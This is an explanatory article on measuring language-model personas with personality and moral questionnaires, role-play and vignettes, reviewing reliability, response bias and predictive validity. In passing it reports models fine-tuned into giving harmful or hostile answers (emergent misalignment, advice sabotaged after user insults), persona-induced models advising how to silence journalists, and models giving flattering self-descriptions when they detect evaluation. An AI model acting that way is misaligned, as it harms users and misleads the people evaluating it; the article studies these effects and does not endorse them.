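# Measuring a language model's persona with questionnaires, role-play and moral vignettes

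## What a persona is, and what a test of one has to show

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and a person who talks with one meets something like a character, which has a manner, expresses opinions and appears to hold values. Researchers have borrowed tools from psychology to measure that character, including personality questionnaires, moral questionnaires and short stories about right and wrong. They also tell a model to play someone else, such as a tour guide or a villain, and ask it the same questions again. They hope to learn from the answers which traits and values the model expresses, how stable these are, and whether further training has changed them.

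The usual word for such a character is *persona*. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes that researchers use the word vaguely, and defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across the texts of one speaker. Someone may write formally at work and casually with friends and still have a single persona, as long as they respond consistently to a given situation. Persona and situation together then predict behaviour. A score that describes a persona should therefore help to predict what the model does in situations that the test left out.

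### How a text predictor comes to have a character

Developers train a chatbot's model in two main phases. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model cannot do this well without modelling people. In their example, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. It also has to model the speakers when it continues a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum. A model that has only been pre-trained, which researchers call a base model, can therefore produce many characters.

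To make a chatbot out of the model, developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and let the model write the Assistant's lines. In the second phase, post-training, they adjust the model to make those lines more helpful and accurate. The persona selection model is the claim that the model still simulates characters after post-training, which picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant is therefore distinct from the model that writes it. If a chatbot with no assigned role scores high on agreeableness, the score describes the Assistant, and the same model may be able to write a very disagreeable character on request.

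Marks and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence for the theory. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human author would. Other researchers found a direction of activity inside several models that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists before post-training, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Training the Assistant to do one odd thing also tends to make it more like the sort of person who would do that thing. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea is new, and they are unsure how complete it is, since something other than the persona might also drive a chatbot's behaviour. They add that the parts of a network that post-training has reused may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would bias the internal evidence towards the theory.

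A more recent experiment is somewhat hard to reconcile with the account. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning (further training on a small, specific dataset) of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one human character helps another. In 100 of the stories, the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. In ordinary chats after this training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. After training on harmless stories alone, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user. In related experiments, the Assistant picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones.

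None of these characters was an AI, and during training the Assistant only wrote the stories. Inventing a saboteur does not make an author one, so the persona selection model does not obviously predict this result, and the paper itself suggests that the two may conflict. But characters who resemble the Assistant had a stronger effect on it, which fits the broader idea that the model represents the Assistant as one character among others. Either way, training data that never mentions the Assistant can change its traits, which is one reason to measure them.

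### From answers to a score

An *instrument* is any standard procedure that turns a model's answers into scores, and an *item* is one of its questions or statements. One common personality instrument is the *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, which John, Donahue and Kentle developed in 1991. It measures five traits: Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Neuroticism and Openness. Its 44 items are short phrases that complete the sentence "I see myself as someone who...", and the respondent rates each one from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), with 3 meaning neither agree nor disagree.

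Sixteen of the items are reverse-keyed, which means that agreement counts against the trait. The scorer subtracts these ratings from 6, so that a 1 becomes a 5 and a 2 becomes a 4, and then takes the mean of all the items that belong to the trait. Here is the calculation for Extraversion, with invented ratings:

| Item | Rating | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Is talkative | 4 | 4 |
| Is reserved (reversed) | 2 | 4 |
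| Is full of energy | 4 | 4 |
| Generates a lot of enthusiasm | 5 | 5 |
| Tends to be quiet (reversed) | 2 | 4 |
| Has an assertive personality | 3 | 3 |
| Is sometimes shy, inhibited (reversed) | 1 | 5 |
| Is outgoing, sociable | 4 | 4 |

The eight values add up to 33, and the trait score is 33/8, or about 4.1.

Questionnaires include reversed items because some respondents agree with statements more or less regardless of content, a tendency psychologists call acquiescence. As Soto and John (2017) explain in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, a scale with equal numbers of normal and reversed items cancels this out, but the original inventory's scales are not balanced. A respondent who answered 5 to everything would score 3.5 on Extraversion, where three of the eight items are reversed, and 4.2 on Openness, where only two of the ten are.

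The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008), the standard moral instrument, has no reversed items. It rests on the theory that human morality has five foundations: Harm/Care, Fairness/Reciprocity, In-group/Loyalty, Authority/Respect and Purity/Sanctity. Half of it asks how relevant certain considerations are to the respondent's judgments of right and wrong, such as whether someone was cruel. The other half asks for agreement with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue." Both halves use ratings from 0 to 5. The agreement scale has no neutral midpoint, since 2 means "slightly disagree" and 3 means "slightly agree".

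The printed form has 32 questions, two of which are there only to catch people who are not paying attention (one asks whether it matters morally that someone was good at math). The other 30 are scored, six for each foundation. The printed scoring method is to add the six ratings, which gives a score from 0 to 30. On that scale, the average politically moderate American scores 20.2 on Harm/Care and 12.6 on Purity/Sanctity. Studies of language models usually average the ratings instead, so the same American would score about 3.4 and 2.1. A respondent who answered 5 to every question would score 5 on all five foundations, which could be mistaken for very strong moral conviction.

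A *persona profile* is the set of five trait scores or five foundation scores. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) obtain a profile from a model by sending each item in a separate request, so that earlier questions cannot influence later ones. They ask for the number first and then the reasoning. They repeat each item ten times because a model chooses its words partly at random and may give different ratings.

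If the request assigns no role, the model's answers are *own-voice* and describe the Assistant persona. If the request begins by assigning a role, the answers are *in-character*. One prompt in Costa and Vicente (2026), *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, casts the model as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora and asks whether all children need to learn respect for authority. The model's rating is some evidence of how it imagines such a guide, but reveals little about the Assistant. In-character answers from many different roles can show whether the model is able to tell characters apart and portray each one consistently, which own-voice answers cannot show.

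### Reliability and validity

Psychologists check an instrument's reliability and validity before they trust its scores. *Reliability* is the extent to which repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. For example, a model that rates "Is talkative" 4 should give about the same rating to "Talks a lot". *Validity* is the extent to which the instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* that high reliability is necessary for high validity but does not guarantee it. A model that answers 3 to every item gives perfectly repeatable scores that don't describe a persona.

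Validity comes in several kinds, and *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applies the standard definitions to models:

- *Convergent validity*: the score agrees with other measures of the same trait. Models that score high on Extraversion in one questionnaire should score high on it in another.
- *Discriminant validity*: the score is suitably unrelated to measures of different traits. A model's Extraversion score should not simply rise and fall with its Conscientiousness score.
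- *Predictive validity*: the score forecasts relevant behaviour outside the questionnaire. A model that scores high on Agreeableness should stay kinder to a rude user than one that scores low. (The 2023 paper calls this criterion validity; Jung and colleagues test a close relative, ecological validity, with everyday tasks such as writing reference letters.)

For people, researchers estimate all of these from correlations across a sample of individuals. For language models, it is unclear what the sample should be. Jung and colleagues treat each model as one individual and compare 17 of them. The 2023 paper put many persona descriptions into the prompts and treated the results as a sample. With that approach, whether an instrument passes may depend on which personas are used. An instrument could also pass under one approach and fail under the other.

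### Emergent misalignment and persona collapse

Much of the interest in measuring personas comes from an unexpected finding in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. They use the term *emergent misalignment* for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data.

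According to the persona selection model, the training moves the Assistant towards a malicious character because a person who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely than most to be malicious. On this view, the model's stock of characters stays intact and only the choice among them changes. Costa and Vicente propose that the training also causes *persona-model collapse*, which is damage to the model's capacity to represent personas, distinguish them and keep them consistent. The two kinds of change can occur together.

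Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, use "persona collapse" for something else, which is better named *population homogenization*. They assign a model many different personas, as one might to simulate a survey, and its answers vary less than those of real people. This can happen in an undamaged model. The two senses can describe opposite changes, since Costa and Vicente's harmful fine-tuning moved the average ratings of different characters further apart.

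### What else can move a score

Suppose a model's own-voice score on Authority/Respect rises from 2.5 to 4 after fine-tuning. The Assistant may have become more deferential to authority, or the model may now react differently to some phrase in the items or tend to pick high numbers. Giving one questionnaire once before and once after fine-tuning would not distinguish these explanations, because each would produce the same score.

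Leanings of this sort are common. Jung and colleagues gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. For most models, rewording the items changed no more answers than it did among people. Reversing the order of the answer options has little or no effect on people, but it changed a large share of many models' answers. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test. Marks and colleagues report a similar quirk outside questionnaires. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its reasoning that this was correct, began its reply with "No", and then apologised. The researchers attribute this to a strong bias towards "No" on simple arithmetic questions. If a habit like that carried over to a questionnaire, it would be scored as though it were a trait.

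Wording matters too, at least for questions about who the model is. In one test in *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a version of GPT-4.1 scored 0.80 when the question led it towards the answer and 0.00 when the question was open. The paper also used four methods to make GPT-4.1 adopt the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort, but when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, one refused and three gave advice, so their introductions were a poor guide to their other answers. The required format can also have an effect, as when Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model gave more misaligned answers after being told to answer in JSON, a data format that programmers use.

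Reverse-keyed items expose a model that agrees with everything, but not one that has started choosing the ends of the scale more often. A character who rates "Is talkative" 4 and "Is reserved" 2 scores 4 for extraversion on those two items. If the ratings become 5 and 1, the score rises to 5, and the character looks more extraverted even if only the model's use of the scale has changed. Averaging can also hide a change completely. Six ratings of 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 and 3 have a mean of 2.5, and so do six ratings of 0, 5, 0, 5, 0 and 5.

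Separating these explanations requires changing one thing at a time: the wording with the persona held fixed, then the order or range of the scale, then the persona itself. It also helps to look at what the model does without a scale. If the higher Authority score persists when the scale is reversed, and the model also becomes more inclined to advise users to obey their bosses, a change in the Assistant is a good explanation. If the rise disappears when the scale is reversed, there is little reason to think the persona changed.

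## Personality and value questionnaires answered as the model itself

Early studies that asked models to answer as themselves mostly reused questionnaires that psychologists had written for people. In *AI Psychometrics* (2024), Pellert, Lechner and colleagues gave models standard inventories of personality, values, moral foundations and beliefs about gender. They assumed that a model inevitably acquires traits, "metaphorically speaking", from the many people who wrote its training text. A person fills in such an inventory in one sitting, but researchers have to decide how to put the questions to a model, and their choice can affect the scores.

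### Giving a questionnaire to a model

A researcher can paste the whole questionnaire into one message, ask the items one after another in a single conversation, or start a fresh conversation for each item. According to Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, past attempts that used a single message got skewed results because each answer built on the previous one. A model that has just rated "Is talkative" 5 is continuing a text whose speaker is talkative, so it may rate "Is outgoing, sociable" to match. The answers then agree partly because earlier ones influenced later ones. Fresh conversations prevent this but are less like ordinary use, in which a chatbot's earlier replies remain part of the conversation.

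Researchers can also obtain a rating in more than one way. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Suppose it gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.2, 4 a probability of 0.5 and 5 a probability of 0.3. A researcher who samples many answers will see all three digits, with a mean of about 4.1. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at temperature zero the model chooses the most probable digit, 4. A researcher who can see the probabilities can also take 4 directly as the top-ranked digit, without having the model write an answer. The last two methods are easy to repeat, but they don't show how probable the other digits were.

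Chatbots sometimes decline to rate themselves on the grounds that an AI has no personality. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, discouraged this with a prompt that demands a single digit and adds, "If unsure, make your best guess." They discarded a whole run of the questionnaire if any answer was unusable, which removed at most 0.35% of runs in any of their experiments with the original questionnaires. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, restricted the output of open models to the permitted answers. Both methods produce complete data, but a model that must choose a number can't reply that "I like to go to parties" does not apply to it, so a rating of 3 might indicate moderate sociability or might be meaningless.

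### The case that the scores are meaningful

The most thorough defence of these tests is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave 18 models the IPIP-NEO (a free 300-item inventory of the Big Five traits), the 44-item Big Five Inventory, and 11 tests of related matters such as aggression and creativity. They put each item in a separate prompt and scored the answers by token probabilities.

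Each respondent was a combination of one of 50 short self-descriptions (one begins "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli"), one of five ways of introducing an item and one of five ways of presenting the scale. The resulting 1,250 respondents provided the variation needed for the statistical analysis. Each model answered 419 items as each respondent, for a total of 523,750 answers.

They measured reliability partly with *Cronbach's alpha*, which is high when the items of a scale rise and fall together from one respondent to the next. For k items with an average correlation of r, the standardised version is

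α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Flan-PaLM 62B, a Google model trained to follow instructions, averaged in the mid to high 0.90s on all the reliability measures. PaLM 62B, a base model of the same size, had alphas from −0.55 to 0.67. However, a long scale can have a high alpha even when its items correlate weakly. The IPIP-NEO has 60 items per trait, and an average correlation of 0.2 between them gives an alpha of 0.94.

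The validity tests were harder to pass. Scores for the same trait on the two personality inventories had an average correlation of 0.90 in GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM model, but about zero in the base Llama 2 models. For discriminant validity, the researchers required this correlation to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average, and five of the 18 models met this criterion. Scores also correlated with scores on related tests much as they do in people. In the largest Flan-PaLM model, for instance, the correlation between Conscientiousness and valuing achievement was 0.74.

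These results show that some models can answer different questionnaires coherently. They are weaker evidence about the Assistant, because every prompt told the model to respond in a way that matched a self-description. The related tests were also questionnaires, so a model that has learned from its training text that agreeable people deny being aggressive would do well, however it behaves with users.

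### Agreement with opposite statements

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tested whether models contradict themselves. They used a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that includes opposing statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". After reversing the scores of the second kind, they subtracted the average score on reversed items from the average on normal items. A consistent respondent gets about 0, and one who gives every item the maximum of 5 gets 4. More than a million people who had taken the test online averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of those people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5.

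Those models are old now, but Meyer and colleagues found the same problem in 2026 in a panel of 56 models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. Their method separates the trait from what they call response bias, a lean towards one end of the scale regardless of what the item asks. Let F be a respondent's average raw rating on the normal items and R the average on the reversed items, before any reversal. On a scale from 1 to 5, the estimates are

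trait = 3 + (F − R)/2  and  bias = (F + R)/2 − 3.

The first row below uses the invented Extraversion ratings from the previous section, and the other two rows are also invented.

| Respondent | F | R | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier example | 4.0 | 1.7 | 4.2 | −0.2 |
| An extravert who leans towards agreeing | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| Someone who answers 4 to everything | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |

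F and R correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. On the Neuroticism scale of the IPIP-NEO, the correlation was −0.82 across 20,993 people and +0.68 across the 56 models. A correlation of ρ implies that bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents, which is 9% for these people and 84% for the models. Across all five traits, the shares were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

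Five of the models, all with open weights, answered every item with the same number, but excluding them did not change the sign of any correlation. Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so the bias was not simply a tendency to please.

Meyer and colleagues also show that such a bias can make a measure look reliable. They added 24 measures of risk-taking, including gambling tasks, and compared measures with different proportions of reversed items. In measures with few or no reversed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally count as excellent. The correlation fell to about zero when half the items were reversed. The pattern held in all ten conditions, which varied whether the conversation was fresh or shared, whether the researchers used written answers or probabilities, and the direction of the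 scale.

The 81–90% is a share of the *differences* between models, so it could be high even if the bias were modest. If every developer trained much the same polite, diligent Assistant, models would differ little in their traits, and bias would account for most of the differences in their scores. The size of the bias matters more for judging a single model. In the ten proprietary models, the typical bias on Agreeableness and Conscientiousness was no larger than the typical person's, and on Openness and Extraversion it was about twice as large. (Part of a person's apparent bias is noise, and after allowing for that, the models were more biased throughout.) I would therefore distrust a ranking of models by personality more than a large change in one model's scores, provided the researchers estimate bias before and after the change.

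The Moral Foundations Questionnaire can't meet that condition because it has no reversed items. Meyer and colleagues studied only personality and risk, so we don't know how large the problem is in moral questionnaires.

### Five traits, or fewer

A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* across two groups if respondents with the same level of the trait tend to answer alike, whichever group they belong to. Formally, F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), where F is the probability distribution of the answers x, w is the level of the trait and v is the group. If this condition doesn't hold between people and language models, a model and a person who both answer 4 may not have the same level of the trait.

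Nobody can observe w directly, so researchers compare how the items correlate. People's answers to the BFI-2, the 60-item successor to the Big Five Inventory, form five clusters, one per trait, and reversed items correlate negatively with normal items for the same trait. Sühr and colleagues looked for these clusters in 100 completed questionnaires per model in each of three set-ups. In two, they assigned personas and asked the items either separately or in one conversation. In the third, they assigned no persona but fixed the model's first answer and let it answer the remaining 59 items. None of the set-ups produced the five clusters in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, although GPT-4 partly separated the normal items from the reversed ones. With neither a persona nor a fixed first answer, the models' answers varied too little for the analysis to work.

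The items may be at fault, since many of them assume a human life. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 244 models. Items adapted for language models could adequately cover what they were meant to measure, while the original items did not. But even with the adapted items, four of the five traits were nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores.

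Models may answer according to a single dimension that runs from badly behaved to well behaved. The data from Serapio-García and colleagues also offer some support for this. GPT-4o's correlation between matching traits was 0.90, which was 0.48 higher than its average correlation between different traits. That average was therefore about 0.42, which is high for traits that are only weakly related in people.

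The favourable and unfavourable findings conflict less than they seem to. The IPIP-NEO has nearly equal numbers of normal and reversed items, so a tendency to agree would push the two halves of the scale in opposite directions once scored, and can't explain an alpha above 0.90. Something more like a trait must vary when the same model receives 1,250 different prompts. Meyer and colleagues instead compared different models with no description attached, and found mostly differences in how the models used the scale. A capable model seems to answer a questionnaire differently for different characters, even where the answers can't distinguish one company's Assistant from another's.

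### Flattering answers

People often describe themselves as better than they are, particularly when they are being assessed, and Salecha and colleagues reported in 2024 that models do something similar. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in this study, responses to Big Five surveys moved towards the desirable end of each trait once models could infer that they were being evaluated. This matters for the design of later studies such as that of Tosato and colleagues, whose prompt opens by telling the model that it is taking part in a psychological evaluation.

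Later work suggests that training is part of the cause. Zierahn and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on desirable traits than their base versions. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models described themselves as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, and as less neurotic, manipulative, narcissistic and callous. The larger models' scores fell outside the range typical of people.

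A direct comparison with people appeared in November 2026. Körner, Osterholz and Egloff questioned seven models ten times each and 70 people once, all in German, according to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*. The models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and several older systems, rated themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. The models' profiles were also fairly stable across the ten runs. This stability does not show that a score reflects a trait, since Meyer and colleagues found that response biases are stable too.

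The Mainz researchers also asked the people and the models to describe their interests, hopes and behaviour under stress in their own words. Ten human raters judged the writers' personalities from these texts. They scored the models higher than the people on every trait examined, with the largest gap on emotional stability. The models therefore make a favourable impression in free text as well as on rating scales. However, the raters could tell human from AI texts 83% of the time, so their ideas about chatbots may have influenced their judgments.

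It is harder to judge whether this is a bias in a model than in a person, because developers train the Assistant to be considerate, and a 5 for "Is considerate and kind to almost everyone" may be accurate. The clearest sign of a problem is a score that changes when the model can detect that it is being tested.

Questionnaires written for people sometimes include checks for dishonest or careless answers. The short Eysenck questionnaire that Amidei and colleagues used has a six-item "lie" scale. Such scales typically ask about small faults that almost everyone has, such as ever having cheated at a game. They are hard to apply to a chatbot because it may be telling the truth when it denies every fault, whereas a person would probably be lying. Checks for inconsistent answers are easier to apply to models. *MindShift* (2025) used one from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical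 test, and found that models above the usual human cutoff gave untrustworthy scores.

### Order, wording and earlier answers

Tosato and colleagues measured how much scores change when the persona should stay the same. They gave models the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item test of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. Each model answered the items in 250 random orders and, in a separate experiment, answered 100 rewordings of each item. Most experiments used a temperature of zero so that the changes would come from the questionnaire and not from random sampling.

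The answers varied less in larger models, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the items of an eight-item scale each had that standard deviation and varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1. But the items may well not be independent, since one early answer in a shared conversation could shift many later ones in the same direction.

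Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the context made models with under 50 billion parameters much less consistent and the four larger models more consistent. Neither result shows which procedure gives the better score, because a model that sticks to its first few answers will look consistent even though those answers may have been accidental.

Asking models to reason before answering generally made their ratings more variable. Tosato and colleagues attribute this to models producing different justifications on different runs, which then lead to different ratings. The experiment used a temperature of 0.6 for all models, so sampling was somewhat random with or without reasoning. Reasoning also tended to make models more confident in their final ratings, so a model's confidence in a rating is a poor guide to whether it will give the same one on the next run.

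The researchers also rewrote items that seemed too human, changing "Is depressed, blue", for example, to "Focuses on negative aspects". Ratings of the new items varied about as much as ratings of the originals. Together with the results of Zierahn and colleagues, this suggests that rewording a question to make more sense doesn't necessarily make the answer more dependable.

### Changing the language

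Translation is a more drastic rewording. *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* (PCWPlus, October 2026) reports on a study in *Royal Society Open Science* in which researchers in China gave the BFI-2 to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat in English and Chinese. They also tested Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral, in French, and ran every test 30 times. GPT-4o's average Openness score was 4.74 in English and 4.03 in Chinese. With 30 runs in each language, the 0.71 gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

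The meaning of the gap is less clear. The Chinese items may be slightly harder to agree with, or the model may portray a different sort of speaker in Chinese. The model might also avoid the ends of the scale more in one language than in the other, and the BFI-2's balanced scales do not correct for this. Avoiding the ends would lower high scores and raise low ones, so a drop in Openness with no rise in Neuroticism would be evidence against this explanation.

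UOC's *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used* reports that ChatGPT's answers also changed when it conversed with English speakers from different countries, and that they followed stereotypes of each country. Translation therefore can't fully explain why its answers change. Mentioning a country may work much like a weak instruction to play someone from there. When a model answers a questionnaire as itself, the resulting profile describes it in a particular language and setting, so a study in English alone can't establish how the Assistant describes itself in other languages or settings.

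### Values, forced choices and scenarios

Some other formats, such as the value inventory, avoid particular weaknesses of the rating scale. Each item in Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person, for instance someone who finds it important to form independent opinions, and asks how much the respondent resembles that person, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The scorer then usually subtracts the respondent's average rating from the score for each value. If a model rates achievement 5, security 4 and power 3, its average is 4 and the centred scores are +1, 0 and −1. A model that rated everything one point higher would get the same centred scores.

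Centring removes a uniform lean towards one end of the scale, so the profile describes a model's priorities and can't show that it has come to care more about everything. Centring doesn't remove effects of wording or order, or a reaction to one kind of item. Jung and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, mention a value test that showed low validity when researchers gave it to language models.

In a forced-choice questionnaire, respondents choose between statements, so they cannot agree with both. An invented example is "Which describes you better, and by how much: 'I make friends easily' or 'I pay attention to details'?" *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) pairs statements of similar desirability so that neither answer is the flattering one. The researchers started with 98 Big Five statements and had each one rated on a nine-point scale for how desirable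 it would be in an adult.

Pairing statements that people rate as equally desirable deals with two problems at once, but the ratings are for an adult human. In an AI assistant, attention to detail may be far more desirable than making friends, so a pair that is balanced for people could still have a flattering answer for a chatbot. A model may also favour whichever statement comes first, which a researcher can check by presenting every pair in both orders. And under simple scoring, with one point per choice, a point for one trait is a point lost to another, so a model can't score high on all five traits even if high scores would be accurate.

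In scenario-based tests, the model chooses what it would do in a situation instead of describing itself. The best-known example for language models is TRAIT, introduced in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024). In an item of this style, again invented, your team has finished a project a day early, and you can organise a dinner, go round thanking people, go home to read, or send a short note. The first two answers would count towards Extraversion. A concrete situation leaves less room for a vague, flattering self-image, and the model does not have to judge whether it "is talkative".

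The model still picks a labelled option, however. In the gambling tasks of Meyer and colleagues, a model that always chose option B would look fond of risk if B were always the risky gamble. Balancing which label goes with which kind of answer corrects for this, and when the researchers did so, the apparent consistency of the models' choices mostly disappeared. The question format can also change how models rank. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared direct statements with scenarios written for the same dimensions. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

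## Whether questionnaire answers predict behaviour

Contreras compared direct statements with scenarios, and in both formats the model says what it would do. A harder test is to give the model a task and check whether its behaviour matches its self-description. Questionnaires have mostly failed this test, which measures their predictive validity.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues (2025) gave models personality questionnaires and, in separate conversations, behavioural tasks from psychology. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that these questionnaires produced coherent profiles that did not predict the models' choices. In a card game that measures risk-taking, the links between traits and choices matched those found in people about as often as expected by chance. The links matched most often in a test of how well models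 judge their own confidence, particularly for larger models.

Jung and colleagues found a similar result. Across 17 models, scores on sexism, racism and morality had weak to negative correlations with behaviour in everyday tasks. With so few models, a moderate negative correlation may be due to chance, but a good score clearly did not guarantee good behaviour.

These failures have several possible explanations. Models may be unable to describe their own behaviour. The questionnaires may cover things that matter in people but not in chatbots. Or the traits may be too broad to predict specific behaviours. Even in people, a Big Five score rarely correlates with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20. Two studies from 2026 examine the second and third explanations.

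### A questionnaire written for language models

Contreras began with habits that are known to vary between models, such as agreeing too readily with users, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Contreras wrote 20 direct statements and five scenarios for each of 12 such habits, 300 items in all. One statement is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Twenty-five models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation.

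The 12 tendencies were only a guide for writing items. To find which traits the answers reflected, Contreras used factor analysis, which identifies groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. It produced five groups, or factors, containing 100 of the 240 direct statements. The same five appeared when Contreras analysed the first 15 runs and the last 15 separately.

Contreras wrote 20 ordinary-sounding requests, four for each factor, to elicit behaviour for comparison. A request for restaurant recommendations, for instance, let the model express an opinion without requiring one. Each model answered each request five times, giving 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on five statements, such as "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked." Three language models rated all 2,500 on the same statements, except that none rated replies from its own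 developer's models.

The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | High scorers are supposed to | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapt to the user and engage | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | stay in scope and withhold judgment | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | be cautious and refuse unclear requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
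| Boldness | be original and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | add disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges agreed moderately well about how the models differed, so there were real differences for a good questionnaire to detect. The models' self-reports mostly did not reflect these differences. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. People rated Llama 4 Maverick well above average for guardedness, though its own answers placed it near the average.

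Noisy ratings can't explain most of this. Random error in two measures limits how strongly they can correlate, and the limit is

highest observable correlation = √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2).

For Guardedness, the human ratings had a reliability of 0.62 and the self-reports 0.975, so even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a correlation of about 0.78. The observed correlation was −0.14. For Verbosity, the ratings were less reliable (0.31) and the maximum expected correlation was 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.40, or 71% of that maximum.

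One weakness of this comparison is that the ratings covered replies to all 20 requests, most of which gave a model little reason to be cautious. On the four requests designed to elicit caution, the correlation for Guardedness was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.62. Self-reported caution may therefore have some predictive value in situations that call for caution, but each model had only six to nine ratings on those four requests, too few to be sure.

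### Why reliable scores failed to predict

The questionnaire was highly reliable by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.93 and 0.97 for every factor, and scores from the two halves of the runs correlated at 0.965 or more. But we can't tell from these figures what the items have in common.

The published scoring key suggests that some scores may reflect a tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. Agreeing with any of the 29 Responsiveness statements lowers the score, even though some of them contradict each other. For example, one describes treating a user's instructions as a starting point, and another describes following them exactly, even when the model thinks a different approach would work better. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest Responsiveness score, 1.49, which means that its average rating of these statements was about 4.5 out of 5. It also had the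 highest score on Verbosity, where agreement mostly raises the score. A strong tendency to agree would produce both results.

Contreras acknowledges that such a lean may inflate internal consistency, as Meyer and colleagues found with other questionnaires. The lean also limits what the study can establish. Contreras dealt with the objection that questionnaires designed for humans contain the wrong questions for models by writing items about chatbot behaviour. But if much of a score reflects how readily a model agrees, the score would predict behaviour poorly whatever the items were about. A questionnaire that balanced opposing statements within each factor might predict behaviour better.

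Verbosity may have done better because its items describe concrete habits that are neither very flattering nor very embarrassing. People's ratings of themselves also agree most with their acquaintances' ratings on traits of this kind. However, self-reported Verbosity correlated only weakly with the number of words in a model's replies (0.12), and more strongly with the number of offers to continue, such as "let me know" (0.35). This makes some sense, because the human raters were judging whether a reply contained more than the user had asked for, and even a short reply can do that.

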